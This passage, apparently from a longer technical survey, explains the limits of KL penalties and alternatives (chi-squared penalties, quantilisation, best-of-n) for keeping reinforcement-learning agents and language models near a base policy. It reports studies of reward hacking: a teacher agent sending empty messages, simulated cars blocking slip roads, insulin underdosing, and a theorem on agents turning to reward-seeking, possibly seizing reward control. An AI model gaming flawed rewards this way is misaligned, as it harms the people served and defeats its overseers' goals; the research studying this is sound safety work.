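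Equally good answers therefore no longer keep the proportions they had in the base model, and a weaker penalty increases the distortion. The model's answers can end up less varied than those of the people who wrote its training text, even if every rater only slightly prefers familiar wording. A designer who wants human-like variety needs data on how often people give each answer, because ratings record only which answers people prefer.

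Verbalized sampling tries to recover some variety without retraining by prompting the model to describe a distribution over possible answers instead of giving just one. According to *Forty Shades of Blue*, methods of this kind can partly make up for the lost diversity, which suggests that training has made many alternatives less likely without erasing them.

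## Why a small divergence can still permit untypical behaviour

The KL penalty does not always keep an agent's behaviour varied or typical. An agent with a modest divergence from a human anchor can still regularly do things that people almost never do, because the divergence is an average over the agent's behaviour, and an action that is rare among people adds to it only in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity.

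### What a given divergence allows

Suppose the base policy takes an action with probability b and the agent takes it with probability p. The smallest divergence that allows this is

p log( p/b ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − b) )

and the agent achieves it by keeping all other actions in their original proportions. Setting the expression equal to a limit on the total divergence gives the highest probability that the action can reach.

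| Probability under the base | Limit of 0.1 nats | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

If people mount the pavement on one approach in a million, an agent allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from human behaviour can do it on 76% of approaches. An agent allowed 1 nat can do it on 9.5%, and this falls only to 5.9% if people do it a thousand times less often.

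These are upper limits, and an agent will reach them only if the action's reward is high enough. If the divergence is penalised with weight β instead of limited, a one-in-a-million action becomes as likely as all the others together when its reward is 13.8β higher than theirs, a difference of 1.4 when β is 0.1.

### Close to the clone but far from the person

A human anchor is usually a model trained to imitate people, so the penalty keeps the agent close to that model rather than to people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with two outcomes to show that an agent can be close to the model and very far from the person it imitates.

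Suppose a driver never mounts the pavement at the junction, but the clone gives this a probability of 0.5% because its data cannot rule it out. The driver's divergence from the clone is −log 0.995, or 0.005 nats, so the clone is almost perfect by the measure that behavioural cloning minimises. An agent that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the driver, because it sometimes does something the driver never does. An agent allowed to diverge from the clone by 1 nat can mount the pavement on 30% of approaches.

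Rudner and colleagues' anchors failed because they were overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Here the clone is suitably uncertain, and the agent exploits that uncertainty.

### Why more data may not help

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for one idealised imitator, the problem hardly shrinks as the imitator learns from more data. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable model of the person. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of its program in bits, so simpler models start with more weight. The imitator then raises the weight of models that predicted the person's past actions well, and takes a weighted average of all the models' predictions.

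The proof has six steps:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened before, such as the agent being about to email the White House.
2. For every program that the imitator considers, there is a second program that behaves identically until the event, and then pursues reward almost perfectly.
3. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits. These describe the event, the reward, a target score and a search for a policy that reaches it. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first program.
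4. The two programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier data can favour one over the other.
5. When the event happens, programs that now predict reward-seeking hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.
6. An agent that pursues reward from then on has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ log 2 nats over the rest of its life.

The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that still holds.

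Suppose Δ is 100 bits. The whole departure then adds at most 69 nats to the KL divergence, an average of less than 0.0001 nats per action over a million actions. This bound does not depend on what the person did, so it holds however safely they behaved. Before the event, the agent can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence and leaves its entire KL budget for later.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

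The theorem is less of a concern when the KL budget is very small. Ten nats is about 14 bits, and a program that searches for a good policy is probably much longer than that. The result is more worrying for agents that run for a long time, because their total budget can be large even if the limit on each action is strict.

The theorem shows that the agent can earn a nearly perfect score, but not that doing so is harmful. To support the claim of harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that near-perfect scores on an imperfect reward tend to require extreme behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward itself.

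KL divergence is still safer than some alternatives. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1 on this distance, an agent could move 10% of its probability to the highest-reward action even if the base policy never takes it, which a finite limit on KL divergence would prevent.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

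Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy. Another model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. A weak one made no difference once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one prevented it from learning at all. The researchers therefore designed the policy network to limit the total divergence, to 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

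The agents learned to send empty messages, and the student tended to reply with empty messages too. The sentiment model scored these replies as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many fit in one conversation. The agents used most of the allowed KL divergence in the first few turns. Further empty turns added very little, because Mixtral assigns a high probability to another blank turn after a run of them. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A limit of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the agent produced empty replies less reliably.

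The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base, 85% | Base, 71% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base, 89% | Base, 96% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the budget halved the average divergence per token, but silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how unusual a whole conversation will be.

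Nobody measured how often real teachers behave like this. Cohen and colleagues doubt that it happens in even one conversation in 22,000 (roughly e^10). If they are right, an agent that always did it would have a KL divergence of more than 10 nats from people while staying within 10 nats of the model. The argument is much weaker for an agent that does it only sometimes. If half of its conversations went this way, the human rate would have to be below about one in two billion for its divergence from people to exceed 10 nats.

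The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer a language model into a simple pattern with only a small divergence, and that the pattern can be worse than the model's usual behaviour. But the theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which Mixtral is not. It also relies on reward-seeking being simple because a short program can search for it, whereas silence is simple for other reasons.

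### A base policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that action has under any of them.

Suppose two models of a driver remain plausible. One predicts that the driver will wait 70% of the time, edge forward 25% and cut in 5%. The other predicts 60%, 40% and 0%. The pessimistic imitator gives each manoeuvre the lower of its two probabilities, so it waits 60% of the time, edges forward 25% and never cuts in. It asks a person for help the remaining 15% of the time.

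If the true model of the driver is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the driver does. The agent's divergence from the driver is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also holds for the driver. A designer can make the true model likely to stay in the set permanently by sufficiently lowering the weight a model needs to be included, but the imitator then asks for help more often.

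Requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many. For example, the sum is finite if the probability of a request falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, yet the expected number of requests in the first 10,000 steps is about 200.

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so the researchers could not test it. Several separately trained neural networks might approximate the set of models, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic. Even a perfect version would rule out only what people never do. If people do something once in a million times, a KL limit of 10 nats still lets the agent do it up to 76% of the time.

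*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also has the agent defer to trusted mentors, which can be people or AI policies. The Bayesian agent normally maximises reward, but hands control to a mentor when its estimate of future reward falls too low. It also follows a mentor at random intervals, less and less often, to learn good strategies it might otherwise miss. The aim is for the agent to avoid any action that all the mentors would avoid.

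In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Another gave the example of curing malaria, where people can recognise success even if they would never have thought of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable agent achieves. A commenter also suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. A silent teacher might look much stranger in a summary than it does one token at a time, but the commenter had not tested this.

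### Rewards with extreme errors

The theorem on Bayesian imitation assumes that the reward lies between 0 and 1. A reward with no upper limit can cause a different problem, even if the base policy models people perfectly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential.

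Suppose the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t² under the base policy. An agent can raise its average reward by 10 if it produces errors above 1,000 0.5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its KL divergence from the base policy is then 0.04 nats. Producing errors above a million five times in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.00007 nats. By aiming for rarer and larger errors, the agent can reach any average reward with a divergence as close to zero as it likes. It is no more useful than the base policy, because it almost always behaves the same way.

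This trick stops working if the chance of an error above t falls exponentially, as e^−t. Raising the average error by 10 in this way then requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, whether the agent aims for errors above 1,000 or above a million.

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(reward/β) is infinite for every penalty strength β, so the formula for the tilted policy has no solution.

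Training would not necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still make the agent more useful. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on divergence. Once the reward is very large, an agent at the limit can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by giving good answers the rest of the time.

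In most tests of two reward models for language models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A reward with a maximum, such as a Diplomacy score or +1 for reaching a destination, avoids heavy tails.

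*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. A fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward bounded for some heavy-tailed rewards. The proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t².

Light-tailed errors may still be harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, weakening the penalty makes the agent more useful without limit, but only if usefulness has no maximum and the errors are unrelated to it. They think real reward models violate the second condition.

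Recent experiments confirm that the ordinary penalty may not prevent an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model using scores from a judge that did not reason before scoring. As measured by a stronger judge, the model's exploitation was similar with no penalty and with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. By contrast, the penalty made the larger model much more accurate in Ackermann and colleagues' tests with a language-model judge.

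The KL penalty can even preserve exploits that training would otherwise remove, because it keeps correct answers and equally rewarded exploits in the same proportions as in the base model. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made exploits rarer than they were in the base model. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 brought them back to the base model's level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty therefore helps only when the base model's mixture of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach without it.

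### Similar actions that lead to different situations

An agent can also stay close to the base policy at every decision and still reach states the base policy almost never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for simulated patients with diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less than the base policy would at each dose, and the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

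Limiting the total divergence instead of the divergence at each step would restrict such drift, but this is difficult in a long task because small divergences add up. A divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 doses totals 10 nats, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome the usual one.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the agent and the base visit each situation and take each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average over the agent's behaviour of

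(agent's frequency) / (base's frequency) − 1

The χ² divergence uses the ratio of the frequencies, where KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalises rare behaviour much more. With a χ² limit of 10, a one-in-a-million action can reach a probability of only about 0.3%.

They prove that this penalty gives a guarantee about the designer's true goal. Let r be the correlation between the given reward and the true reward in the base's behaviour. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base, then

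gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in given reward − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation of the given reward. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is negative, so improvement is not guaranteed. There is also a proof that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee.

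The table shows the true reward in four simulated tasks, where higher is better. In the traffic task, the given reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the controlled cars learned to block the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited situations and actions | χ² on visited situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
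| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The ordinary penalty prevented the worst results in every task, but in the glucose and pandemic tasks it did little or no better than the base policy. Nearly all the improvement in the glucose task came from penalising divergence in the situations visited, while most of the improvement in the tomato task came from switching to χ² divergence.

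These figures use the best penalty weight for each method. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess that weight. The method also needs an extra network to estimate how often the agent and the base policy visit each situation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that such penalties give near-optimal results only if the base policy or the given reward is already good enough.

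For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising visited situations is the same as penalising actions, because nothing follows the answer. In this setting, switching from KL to χ² raised the true reward only from 16.81 to 16.94, which is within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

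### Quantilisation

A designer can limit how much more likely any action becomes, instead of limiting an average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes one such method, Jessica Taylor's quantilisation. The agent ranks the base policy's actions by expected reward and samples from the best fraction q.

If q is 10% and the base is the human frequencies at the junction, the best tenth consists of all the cutting in (5%) and a fifth of the edging forward (another 5%). The agent therefore does each half the time and never waits. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base, so the expected harm from the agent's actions is at most 1/q times the base's, whatever kind of harm it is. Quantilisation earns the highest expected reward of any method with this guarantee.

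A quantiliser with q = 10% has a KL divergence from the base policy of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 100,000. An agent with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could take the same action 20% of the time.

A quantiliser's guarantee depends on its base policy. If the base is a clone that mistakenly gives mounting the pavement a probability of 0.5%, a quantiliser with q at 10% may mount the pavement 5% of the time. The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If the agent quantilises ten decisions separately, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 billion times as likely as under the base. Applying the rule once to whole plans would limit the factor to ten. MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

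Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the part of the designer's goal that the stated reward leaves out. With only a lower limit, either pure imitation or pure reward maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilization. With no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

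Carey tested the method by cloning only the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers had higher true scores than reinforcement learning in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when q was 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

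Best-of-n sampling, a common technique for language models, has a similar limit. It draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. An unusual answer can be returned only if it is among the n drawn, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) limits the divergence to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for ten answers.

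A larger n weakens this protection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It may keep rising, or it may rise and then fall as selection increasingly exploits errors in the score. If it falls, a designer who can measure the true reward can look for the best n.

Researchers have tried favouring high scores less strictly or correcting the scores themselves. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and instructions. With 75 candidate actions, choosing randomly but favouring high scores raised the rate of safe completion by eight or nine percentage points, from 43.8%. Favouring them only very weakly lost most of this gain, and no setting was best for both safety and task success under every type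 of scoring error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the selection rule but lowers the scores of answers that are untypical of the base model, where the reward model is least reliable.
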